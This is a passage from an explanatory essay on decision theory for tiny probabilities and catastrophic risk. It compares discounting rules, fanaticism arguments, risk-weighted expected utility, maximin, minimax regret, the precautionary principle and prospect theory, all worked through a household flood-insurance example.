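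A limit also makes the importance of a disaster depend on events that nobody can affect. If enough suffering took place in remote galaxies long ago, the world is already near the limit, and preventing a famine today would achieve almost nothing.

A timid theorist might reply that a small cut in the probability of a huge payoff is still a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with an example. A machine has a 10% chance of being triggered, and saves 1,000 lives if it is. An improved version saves 10,000, but 1% of the time when triggered it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions, and so on. Every version seems clearly better than the last, since it usually saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. The thousandth improved version saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 9.9% and nobody otherwise. A timid theorist who denies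 that this is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000 must reject one of the improvements or give up transitivity.

Recklessness also has difficulties. A reckless theory implies that some loss x₁ is so large that a ½ chance of it is worse than a given sure loss, that some loss x₂ is so large that a ¼ chance of it is worse than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble with a ½ chance of x₁, a ¼ chance of x₂ and so on for ever is therefore worse than every one of its possible outcomes, so you would be relieved whatever happened.

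If a tiny chance of some finite loss is worse than a given sure loss, the same chance of an infinite loss must also be worse. A reckless society would therefore spend everything it had on reducing the chance of an infinite loss, and would stop only if it became certain that such a loss was impossible.

Someone who is unsure which theory is right also can't easily settle on a moderate view. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who ranks gambles by expected utility, takes seriously only theories that do the same, and follows those theories wherever they all agree. They show that this person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. Adding an unbounded function to bounded ones gives an unbounded function, however small its weight. So any credence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless, though one could see this as an objection to treating moral uncertainty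 in this way.

Denying transitivity avoids both sets of problems but allows circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump.

### Four ways to discount

Small-probability discounting is a timid view, so the general objections to timid views apply to it. Its proponents must also specify exactly what to ignore. Kosonen examines several versions of the view and finds a fault in each.

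Naive discounting drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A household with a 1-in-20,000 chance of flooding that used Buffon's threshold would see no advantage in free insurance. That violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse and might turn out better. The result also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. A 1% chance of flooding could be described as 200 floods of different depths, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and naive discounting would ignore them all. Kosonen suggests treating outcomes as the same if the chooser is indifferent between them, but that would not help here because each depth of water does a different amount of damage.

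Lexical discounting uses the ignored outcomes to break ties. The household would now take the free policy, though it still wouldn't pay a cent for it. But suppose the threshold is 3%. Option A has a 50% chance of losing $10 and a 1% chance of losing $100. Option B is the same except that one of the $10 losses, with probability 1%, has become a $100 loss. B can only be worse. Yet once the $100 losses are dropped, A's expected loss is 0.50/0.99 × $10 = $5.05, and B's is 0.49/0.98 × $10 = $5.00. Making a loss bigger has moved it into the part that the rule ignores. (Kosonen's own versions of this example and the next one use gains.)

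State discounting ignores unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. In the last example it drops the same states from both options and then correctly breaks the tie in A's favour. The next example, however, has three options that depend on a random number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2%.

| Number | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$1,000 | −$10 | −$1,000 |
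| 2 | −$1,000 | −$10 | −$1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | −$10 | −$1 |

Between A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is high enough to count, so B is better. Between B and C, the number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%, so the rule excludes it and C is better. Between A and C, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and the rule excludes both, so A is better. The preferences are therefore circular. Fixing the states for all three options at once prevents this, but then removing C can change the ranking of A and B.

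Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulated, ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a small probability at each end and averages the rest. It avoids the faults above but violates the independence axiom. Suppose it cuts 1% from each end. One gamble has a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Another has a 98% chance of winning $1 and a 2% chance of getting nothing. Tail discounting ranks the first gamble higher, and would do so however large the loss. The gambles differ only in 2% of cases, in which the first is a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million and the second gives nothing. If those were the only options, tail discounting would sensibly rank getting nothing higher, so adding the same 98% chance of $1 to both options reverses the ranking.

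A trader can exploit the reversal. You hold the gamble with the possible loss, and you know that if the 2% case arises, you can swap the coin toss for nothing. You would make the swap, so in effect you hold the other gamble, which you now think is worse. You would therefore pay to give up the right to swap, although you could keep the original gamble for free by refusing the swap later.

A more sophisticated rule may not help. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting small probabilities either gives verdicts as reckless as those it was meant to avoid or leads to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out the more practical problem that someone who ignores an unlikely state doesn't care whether it becomes far less likely or how bad it would be. An engineer who ignored one-in-a-million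 failures would see no point in making them ten times rarer or less deadly.

### A million small risks

Suppose a rule lets you ignore a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and you face that chance on a million separate occasions. The probability of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The household can make the same mistake within a year. A 1% yearly chance of flooding is about 1 in 36,500 a day, which is below Buffon's threshold. A household that applied the threshold would therefore pay nothing for insurance sold by the day, but under logarithmic utility it could pay up to $4,550 for insurance sold by the year.

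Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who thinks that discounting is permissible but not obligatory, reply that we should judge relevantly similar choices together. This deals with the household's insurance, since 365 identical days obviously belong together. It is less clear how to group a lifetime of different one-in-a-million risks from gas heaters, ladders and flights. If we group them all, the total will rarely be small enough to ignore. If we group only those with the same cause, the risks we ignore can still add up to a large one. Kosonen adds that the reply doesn't stop the money pump, where the choices are not alike.

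The risks may also be spread over many people. If a million laboratories each run one experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic is again 63%, although no laboratory runs its experiment twice. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) limits Monton's point about living only once to choices about one's own life, because what happens in the world depends on the decisions of countless people, and among so many decisions, some unlikely gambles can succeed.

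### The case for accepting recklessness

Wilkinson goes further and accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research with a tiny chance of eventually creating infinitely many blissful lives. He admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but he gives such intuitions little weight because people generally judge small probabilities badly. He also thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

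If a 90% chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain, a 90% chance of saving two trillion should be better than saving one trillion for certain. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects recklessness must either give up this principle and let rankings change with scale, or make choices depend absurdly on tiny differences in probability.

The argument Wilkinson finds strongest concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Nothing we do now affects its history, but we know little about how well people lived there. The argument relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose a long shot is no better than a safe option. If we are uncertain enough about the Indus Valley, adding its value to both options makes the long shot stochastically dominate the safe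 one, so the long shot must be better. Yet if archaeologists discovered exactly how life there had gone, the long shot would again be no better, whatever they found. We would have to judge the long shot better now, even though we knew that every possible discovery would lead us to judge it no better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that a reckless theory has to reject one of the principles used to argue for it. The principle is that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. But recklessness implies that some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes. Suppose there are two independent gambles of this kind, and the second is better because its prizes are slightly larger. Once we learn how the second turned out, it is worth only a finite prize, and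 the first gamble, still undecided, is better than that. This is true whatever the result, so the principle implies that the second gamble was never better, even though its prizes are larger.

Russell finds a similar problem in the argument about remote galaxies, which relies on separability, the principle that things we cannot affect should not change how we rank our options. Suppose W is a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Games X and Y have the same odds but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either by stochastic dominance. By separability, W here and W again in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But we can link X and Y to W's result with an extra coin flip. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice W's result minus one. On tails, X and Y swap results. Each game still has the right odds, but together they always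 create exactly twice as many lives as W. If only the number of lives matters, the two combinations are equally good, so separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

Weaker versions of both principles escape these contradictions and still support recklessness, but Russell doubts that there is a good reason to accept the weak versions and not the strong ones. He also proves that any theory satisfying a set of fairly weak principles must be reckless about gains, losses or both. For example, the utility function U(n) = −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives, never rises above 0, so it isn't reckless about gains. But if n can be negative, to represent losses, the function falls without limit, to −1,024 at n = −10 and about −1 billion at n = −30. This matters for disasters because a theory that rejects Pascal's Mugging when the stranger makes a promise can still give in when he makes a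 threat.

Russell claims only that every consistent view is very strange, not that recklessness is false. Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of an argument of this type can be defended against the objections. The dispute is unresolved, but it has weakened the claim that recklessness follows from principles nobody could deny.

### Deciding less, or rounding down

Christian Tarsney has proposed a more modest theory, in which stochastic dominance is the only rule for choosing between gambles. If neither option dominates the other, neither is better and either is allowed. This is usually the case for a choice between paying a premium and running a small risk of disaster, if that choice is considered on its own.

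Uncertainty about everything else can change that. Suppose a policy costs $1,000 and covers a 10% chance of losing $11,000 in a disaster. Other losses are zero if the disaster happens, and otherwise equally likely to be $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000. (The example adapts a construction in one of Russell's proofs.) Without the policy, the total loss is $11,000 with probability 10%, and each amount from $1,000 to $10,000 has a probability of 9%. With it, the total is $1,000 with probability 10%, and each amount from $2,000 to $11,000 has a probability of 9%. The policy lowers the chance of losing at least any given amount above $1,000, up to $11,000, so buying it stochastically dominates not buying it. For a one-in-a-million risk, the same construction needs other losses that range up to about a million times the premium. The rule will therefore often require ordinary precautions, but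 may not settle what to do about the most remote risks.

Russell calls this rejection of recklessness half-hearted because the theory allows people to either accept or refuse a reckless gamble. Tarsney considers that an advantage. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks sceptics should consider such gambles optional rather than wrong.

Smith defends rounding down on different grounds, arguing that people have limited time and computing power, so no rule can require them to assign perfectly precise probabilities. If they may ignore an outcome with a probability of exactly zero, they must also be allowed to ignore one whose probability is within some margin of zero. Wilkinson objects that the same reasoning applies to the margin itself. If we may ignore probabilities below ε, a rule that tolerates imprecision should also let us ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and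 eventually every probability.

A simpler objection is that evidence too coarse to distinguish one in a million from zero is usually also too coarse to distinguish one in a million from one in 100,000. Rounding to zero means choosing the most reassuring number in that range. If the possible loss is very large, the higher probabilities contribute most to the expected loss, as in Weitzman's argument about fat tails. Limited precision is a good reason to stop calculating more decimal places and to distrust a stranger who quotes one chance in a quadrillion, but it doesn't show that a risk is negligible.

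### Small risks and small contributions

Discussions of tiny probabilities often fail to distinguish very improbable disasters from fairly probable ones that any one person can hardly affect. Russell cites Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by one part in a million million million million would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. The reduction in risk is tiny in this example, but the risk itself could be 1% or 10%.

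Suppose 100,000 households live behind a levee that has a 1% chance of failing this year, and a failure would cost each household $180,000. Every $100 spent on repairs reduces the chance of failure by one in 10 million. If every household pays $100, the repairs cost $10 million and remove the whole risk, which is an expected loss of $180 million. Yet each household's own $100 will almost certainly make no difference to whether the levee fails.

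A rule that ignores improbable disasters does not justify a household's refusal to pay, since 1% is above every threshold proposed here except the artificial ones in Kosonen's examples. But state discounting can ignore small *changes* in probability, as Kosonen notes, because it considers separately the state in which the levee fails without this household's $100 but holds with it. With Buffon's threshold, every household would ignore that state, and nobody would pay.

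An asteroid risk of one in 10²⁰ raises this section's two questions, whether losses have a limit and whether anyone can trust such a small number. The levee raises neither question, and the flood risk is large enough to estimate in the ordinary way. Spending $100 on the levee reduces the town's expected loss by $1,800, but only 1.8 cents of that goes to the household that pays. A household that cares only about itself will therefore refuse, even if it takes every probability seriously. To get it to contribute, the town would need to impose a tax or convince it that people owe something to their neighbours.

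## Decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcome

Some theorists favor decision rules that give an unlikely disaster more weight than expected utility does, whereas rounding small probabilities down to zero gives it less. Some of the rules they favor need known probabilities, and others are for ambiguity, when people are uncertain about the probabilities themselves.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

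In expected utility theory, the household pays more for insurance than the average payout only because each extra dollar matters less to it than the last. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people can also reasonably care more about what happens in the worse cases. Her *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) summarises a theory in which choices depend on this attitude to risk as well as on utilities and probabilities.

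The theory starts from the worst outcome and adds possible improvements. Without insurance, the household will have at least $20,000 whatever the river does, and it has a 99% chance of a further $180,000. Expected utility multiplies the utility of that improvement by 0.99. Buchak multiplies it by r(0.99), where r is a "risk function" that may differ from person to person. If the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better, then

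REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 99% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.9801 and a 50% chance gets 0.25, so any uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability.

With r(p) = p² and logarithmic utility, the flood has a weight of 1 − 0.9801 = 1.99%, and the most the household should pay for full cover is

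P = 200,000 × (1 − 10^−0.0199) ≈ $8,960.

That is almost twice the $4,550 that expected utility allows. This function makes the household more cautious by roughly doubling the weight of any small chance of the worst outcome, so a one-in-a-million disaster counts as two in a million. Buchak's theory also allows functions that are very steep near certainty, which increase the weight by a larger factor the rarer the disaster is. Under r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), a 1% chance of a flood gets a weight of 10%, so the household should pay up to $41,100, and a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a thousand.

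Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that curved utility cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Suppose the household refuses an even bet of losing $100 or winning $110, as a cautious person might. To explain this by curvature alone, the utility functions used earlier need a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 180, and a household with that coefficient would pay more than $179,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $180,000. With r(p) = p², the household also refuses the bet, because it would want to win about $300 to risk losing $100, but it would pay no more than $8,960 for the insurance.

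### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence that people care about more than expected utility comes from a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the following version in 1979.

| Option | 66% chance | 33% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Risky 1 | $2,400 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Safe 2 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
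| Risky 2 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

In the first pair, 82% of participants chose Safe 1, and in the second, 83% chose Risky 2. No utility function makes both choices right. Within each pair, the two options pay the same in the 66% column, so that column cancels out. Both choices then depend on whether 0.34u(2,400) is greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0). Choosing Safe 1 requires it to be greater, but then Risky 2 is the wrong choice in the second pair.

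The cancelling step relies on the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom. It requires people to rank two options only by the cases in which they differ. Buchak denies that rationality requires this, because the value of a chance can depend on the rest of the gamble. In the first pair, the 1% chance of nothing spoils a guarantee. In the second, there is no guarantee to spoil. Her formula permits both choices if, for example, r(p) = p^1.3 and utility equals dollars. Safe 1 then scores 2,400 against about 2,393 for Risky 1, while Risky 2 scores about 592 against 590 for Safe 2. (The function p² is too cautious for these sums and favours Safe 2.)

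Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak's argument against expected utility is normative, so it does not depend on how many people choose this way. A defender of expected utility can call the choices a mistake, or can redescribe the outcomes so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as worse than simply winning nothing, but Buchak rejects both responses.

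The main objection is that the theory, like tail discounting, lets people make plans they will not carry out. Suppose someone who uses p^1.3 can put off choosing between Safe 1 and Risky 1 until they learn whether the 66% event has happened. If it has, they get $2,400 either way. If it has not, they choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. The formula now scores the gamble at about 2,405, so they take it, although they preferred Safe 1 beforehand. If they foresee this, they will pay up to about $7 to avoid the later choice, even though they could wait and take the $2,400 without paying anything.

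*Risk and Rationality* (Briggs 2015), a review of Buchak's book of the same name, sets out Buchak's reply. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices, so they know they will not follow the plan "wait, then take the sure sum". They have not passed up a better plan, because that plan was never available to them. A resolute chooser settles on a plan at the start and keeps to it, so nobody can exploit them.

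Both replies have a drawback. The sophisticated chooser still pays $7 for protection against their own future preferences, and the resolute one has to take the sure sum when they think the gamble is better. Briggs finds advantages and drawbacks on both sides, and suggests that the theory might supplement expected utility instead of replacing it. The problem is mild for the household, because a policy bought for the year already commits it.

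### A separate term for catastrophe

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky criticizes expected utility more directly. *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (Chichilnisky, 2000) proves the result that Millner used to defend limits on utility. With such limits, expected utility is "insensitive to small-probability events", meaning that a strict preference between two options does not change, however their outcomes are altered in states with a total probability below some ε. Her proof uses ε = δ/6K, where δ is the gap in expected utility between the options and K is the largest absolute value utility can take.

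So ε varies with the premium, unlike Buffon's fixed threshold. Suppose the household's utility runs from 0, for $20,000, to 1, for $200,000. If the policy costs $2,500, the gap in expected utility between buying and not buying is about 0.0045, and ε is about 1 in 1,300. If it costs $4,500, the options are nearly equal and ε is about 1 in 51,000. As the premium approaches $4,550, ε shrinks towards zero.

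The lemma therefore establishes only that a small enough change cannot close a given gap. Expected utility still gives a one-in-a-million disaster a weight of one in a million, so if two policies differ only in that one also covers such a disaster, the household should prefer that one. Chichilnisky concludes that cost-benefit analysis based on expected utility "underestimates" unlikely outcomes, but that follows only if the right weight for them is higher than their probability, which is the point at issue. She also notes that losing all the irrigation water and farm produce in the United States would cut its gross domestic product by at most 2.5%. That is a good reason not to measure a famine by its effect on GDP, whatever its probability, but it does not show that unlikely outcomes should get extra weight.

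She proposes three axioms. A rule for ranking options should be linear and continuous in utility, it should be sensitive to events of low probability, and it should be sensitive to events of high probability. Every rule that satisfies all three has the form

W(x) = λ × (expected utility of x) + (1 − λ) × Φ(x),

where λ is between 0 and 1. The term Φ is meant to express the desire to avoid a catastrophe. Mathematically it is a "purely finitely additive measure", which gives no weight to any bounded set of states. In her simplest example, the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever, and Φ is the level that utility approaches as the numbers grow.

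A finite list of states is always bounded, so Φ is zero and the rule ranks options exactly as expected utility does. The household has only two states, flood and no flood, so it should still pay $4,550. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) later agreed about such cases in *The influence of fear in decisions*, stating that expected utility satisfies all three axioms if no event under consideration has a probability below some positive minimum.

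With infinitely many states the term does have an effect, though an odd one. Suppose the possible floods are numbered in order of height. Φ depends only on outcomes arbitrarily far along the list, so it includes ruin if every flood above the hundredth would ruin the household, but no harm if only the hundredth would. The term therefore doesn't help a planner worried about one specific disaster.

Chichilnisky's informal description suggests a different rule, which adds the utility of the worst possible outcome to expected utility. Suppose the household gives 99% of the weight to expected utility and 1% to the worst case. The highest premium it should pay is again $8,960, because the flood's total weight is 0.99 × 1% + 1% = 1.99%. Under this rule, however, the household should still pay up to $4,550 if the chance of a flood falls to one in a trillion, and nothing if it falls to zero. The rule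 does respond to remote disasters, but these premiums show why such sensitivity is hard to defend. It also breaks her first axiom, because a minimum is not linear.

Because her rule is linear, it also can't explain the Allais choices, though she says it resolves them. If all four options depend on the same events, as in the table above, a linear rule must give the same difference in value to both pairs. But she subtracts an amount for fear of winning nothing when comparing the first pair and not the second. (She also mistakenly attributes the 82% to Risky 1.)

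Chanel and Chichilnisky tested the theory by asking students to imagine that kidnappers would lock them in a room. Each student named the chance of 40 years' detention, with three months otherwise, that would be as bad as a certain detention of intermediate length. The researchers predicted these answers from the student's earlier answers about detentions of some months. Of the 42 students who gave consistent answers, 17 came within a factor of five of the prediction, 19 named a much lower chance and six named a much higher one. Ten of the 19 answered zero, although their earlier answers implied that a small chance should have been acceptable.

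The zeros are hard to reconcile with expected utility, but the other low answers may fit it. The prediction assumed that 40 years is worse than the months only in proportion to its length, and many people would find it far worse than that. The new theory also fits the results too easily. When λ can differ between students, the researchers find the theory compatible with everyone's answers, including some near 50% that they attribute to confusion.

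### When nobody knows the probabilities

The rules so far need a probability for the flood. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses "uncertainty" for cases where we can list the outcomes but cannot assign them any probabilities. He adds a middle category, bounded uncertainty, where we know only the range in which a probability lies.

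The maximin rule uses no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst case is least bad, so the household should pay any premium below $180,000.

Minimax regret compares each result with what the household could have had. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give the standard formula. If w(c, s) is the welfare that option c produces in state s, the rule chooses the c that minimises

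max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)].

The part in brackets is the regret of c in state s, meaning the gap between c and the best option for that state. If the household buys cover for P and the river stays low, its regret is P. If it declines cover and the river floods, its regret is $180,000 − P. Measured in dollars, it should buy if P is below $90,000. With logarithmic utility the limit rises to about $136,800, because the household values the extra dollars lost in an uninsured flood more highly than those spent on the premium.

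Neither answer is sensible for a household that knows anything about its river. If it can put the chance of a flood between 0.5% and 2%, it can apply similar rules to that whole range. A common version of maximin scores each option by its lowest expected utility over the range. For going without cover, the lowest is at a 2% chance of a flood, so the household would pay a premium of at most $9,000.

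Dominitz and Manski apply minimax regret to a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating them aggressively, and who knows only that the chance of illness lies in some interval. If aggressive treatment turns out equally well whether or not the patient is ill, the doctor should treat when the midpoint of the interval is above the chance at which the two options are equally good. Full insurance likewise leaves the household equally well off whether or not the loss occurs, so the most it should pay depends on the midpoint of its range. That midpoint is 1.25%, which gives a maximum premium of $5,670. Someone who thought 0.5% and 2% equally likely and maximised expected utility would pay up to the same amount.

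The table assumes logarithmic utility throughout.

| Rule | What the household knows | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Chance is 1% | $4,550 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Chance is 1% | $8,960 |
| Maximin | A flood is possible | Just under $180,000 |
| Minimax regret | A flood is possible | $136,800 |
| Maximin over the range | Chance is 0.5% to 2% | $9,000 |
| Minimax regret over the range | Chance is 0.5% to 2% | $5,670 |

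Having a rough range of probabilities changes the answer far more than choosing between maximin and minimax regret. The household still needs an upper limit on the probability if it uses a more cautious rule, because without one it would give up most of its wealth.

A third approach recommends an option only if it is better at every probability in the range. Under this rule, the household should buy at prices below $2,290 and decline at prices above $9,000, but the rule gives no recommendation in between. Sunstein's breakeven analysis for regulators is similar. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it without trying to estimate the benefits more precisely.

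One defect of minimax regret is that adding an option that is not chosen can change the choice between the others. Suppose full cover costs $100,000 and the household measures regret in dollars. Its greatest regret is $100,000 if it buys and $80,000 if it declines, so it declines. Now the insurer adds a second policy, which costs $160,000 and pays $390,000 after a flood. The greatest regret from buying this policy is $160,000, which occurs if there is no flood. But after a flood, a household without cover would be $230,000 worse off than if it had bought the second policy, and a household with full cover would be $150,000 worse off. Full cover now has the smallest maximum regret, so the household buys it.

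### Precautions against catastrophe

Many treaties and laws refer to a precautionary principle for regulating dangers of unknown probability. In its strong form, the principle requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this version "literally paralyzing" because every option, including regulation and doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden.

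Sunstein later defended a narrower precautionary principle. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for taking precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, and gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. These first two reasons support correcting a mistake even when the probabilities are known. The third is that the probabilities are sometimes unknown, and maximin then has some appeal. For harm that is irreversible but poorly understood, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends buying an "option", or paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

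The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that maximin is reasonable under three conditions taken from John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for anything beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Suppose one option brings either $100 or being shot, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take the second. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein, who discusses Gardiner's argument, remarks in a footnote that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves some judgment of its probability, so the argument cannot do entirely without probabilities.

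Sunstein's main worry is the condition about gains. If a precaution costs almost nothing, the principle is correct but trivial. Real precautions are usually expensive and may be dangerous themselves. Strict rules on genetically modified crops might remove a remote danger but also deprive very poor people of cheap food. Giving up nuclear power rules out one kind of disaster but may mean burning more fossil fuel. The costs also add up. A society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left to prevent a very bad outcome that has a 90% chance of happening. Likewise, a household that paid $136,800 for flood cover could not do much to protect itself against fire.

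One reply is to apply the rule to the precautions too, comparing the worst case with them to the worst case without them. This ends the paralysis when one worst case is clearly worse. When both are catastrophic, maximin gives little or no reason to prefer either, so the choice has to be made on other grounds.

Economists raised a different objection to Rawls, that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. Given a choice between a bad outcome and a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life, maximin would have us reject the gamble if its remaining chance was of something even slightly worse than the bad outcome. Sunstein answers that this example supplies the probabilities, whereas the case for maximin assumes that nobody knows them. Milton Friedman held that people always act as if they had assigned probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from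 the choices of his two Labradors, which does not mean that the dogs know the odds.

Sunstein concedes that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare. If a range is known, even a wide one, much of the objection to maximin applies again. He advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much a society gives up by avoiding it. If a new technology would bring either a gain of up to $2 billion a year or a loss of up to $10 million, compared with a ban, maximin would ban it, even though a society that can easily bear the loss should not. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable if the danger is a real catastrophe of unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent. Artificial intelligence is one of his examples, but he also warns that eliminating its worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary benefits. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic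 Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood is hard or impossible to quantify, and warns that leaving such outcomes out could badly distort a cost-benefit analysis.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

Even maximin requires a list of possible states of the world. In the standard theory, a state is either on the list or not. Dominitz and Manski try to relax the need for such a list by giving each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers do not have to add up to 1, so a decision maker can raise one without lowering the others.

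One version of minimax regret multiplies the regret in each state by the state's degree of membership, from 0 (excluded) to 1 (fully included), then chooses the option whose largest result is smallest. Suppose the household gives full membership to flood chances from 0.5% to 2%, but has heard that new building upstream might have raised the chance to 10%. If it excludes the 10% chance, the highest premium it would pay is $5,670. If it gives that chance full membership, the figure rises to $22,770, while a membership of 0.2 gives $9,370. The household can therefore give the rumour some weight without treating it as equal to the river records, but its answer depends on a membership value that is difficult to justify.

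The same weighting does not suit every rule. With expected utility, the weights normally reduce to ordinary probabilities once rescaled, but with maximin the weighting can give badly wrong results. An impossible state has a membership of zero, so its weighted welfare is zero. If welfare is always positive, that state becomes the worst case for every option, and all the options tie.

The paper also adds a "residual state" for everything that nobody has thought of. Welfare in that state is unknown by definition, so the decision maker sets limits on how much better one option could be than another if it occurred. Suppose a government is choosing between gradual and rapid cuts in emissions. Across the futures it has listed, the greatest weighted regret is 10 units for rapid cuts and less for gradual cuts. It assumes that in an unforeseen future, rapid cuts would be between 0 and 100 units better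 than gradual ones. The greatest weighted regret from gradual cuts is then at least 100 times the membership of the residual state, so minimax regret favours rapid cuts once that membership exceeds 0.1. Dominitz and Manski present this as a way to make the precautionary principle exact.

The result assumes that surprises can only count against gradual cuts. If rapid cuts could also turn out to be up to 100 units worse in an unforeseen future, both options would have the same maximum regret at any membership of 0.1 or more, and the rule would not choose between them. To recommend a precaution against unforeseen outcomes, the government needs some reason to think that the precaution is less likely than the alternative to bring unpleasant surprises, or would bring smaller ones.

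## How people weight rare events they read about and rare events they live through

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is the best-known account of how people do choose, whereas the theories so far concern how the household should choose. Like expected utility theory, it multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight and adds up the results. But in prospect theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. They also give each outcome a weight that differs from its probability, which psychologists call probability weighting.

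In the 1992 version, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent makes each further dollar matter slightly less than the one before, and the 2.25 makes losses matter more than twice as much as equal gains. If a gamble has one possible loss, with probability p, the weight of that loss is

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ).

With δ = 1, the weight would equal the probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated δ at 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. At 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss counts as about 4%, a 50% chance as 45% and a 99% chance as 95%, so the curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) repeats the 1979 paper's example of Russian roulette, in which people would pay much more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to reduce four bullets to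 three. Either change cuts the chance of death by one in six, but under the formula the weight of death falls by 23 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second.

### The household under prospect theory

The premium and the flood are both losses, so the 2.25 cancels out. The highest premium the household would pay is

P = 180,000 × 0.0397^(1/0.88) ≈ $4,600.

Probability weighting alone would give $7,140. The exponent lowers the figure because a loss of $180,000 feels only about 58 times as bad as a loss of $1,800, though it is 100 times as large.

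This is almost the same as the $4,550 that expected utility theory allows with logarithmic utility. The agreement is a coincidence, because expected utility theory explains the high premium by the falling value of each extra dollar, while the other theory explains it by the inflated weight of the flood. A single insurance purchase therefore cannot show which theory describes the household. To find out, observers would have to vary the chance of a flood.

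| Chance of losing $180,000 | Expected loss | Most it should pay (logarithmic utility) | Most it would pay (prospect theory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $180 | $460 | $790 |
| 1% | $1,800 | $4,550 | $4,600 |
| 10% | $18,000 | $41,100 | $24,100 |
| 50% | $90,000 | $136,800 | $73,400 |

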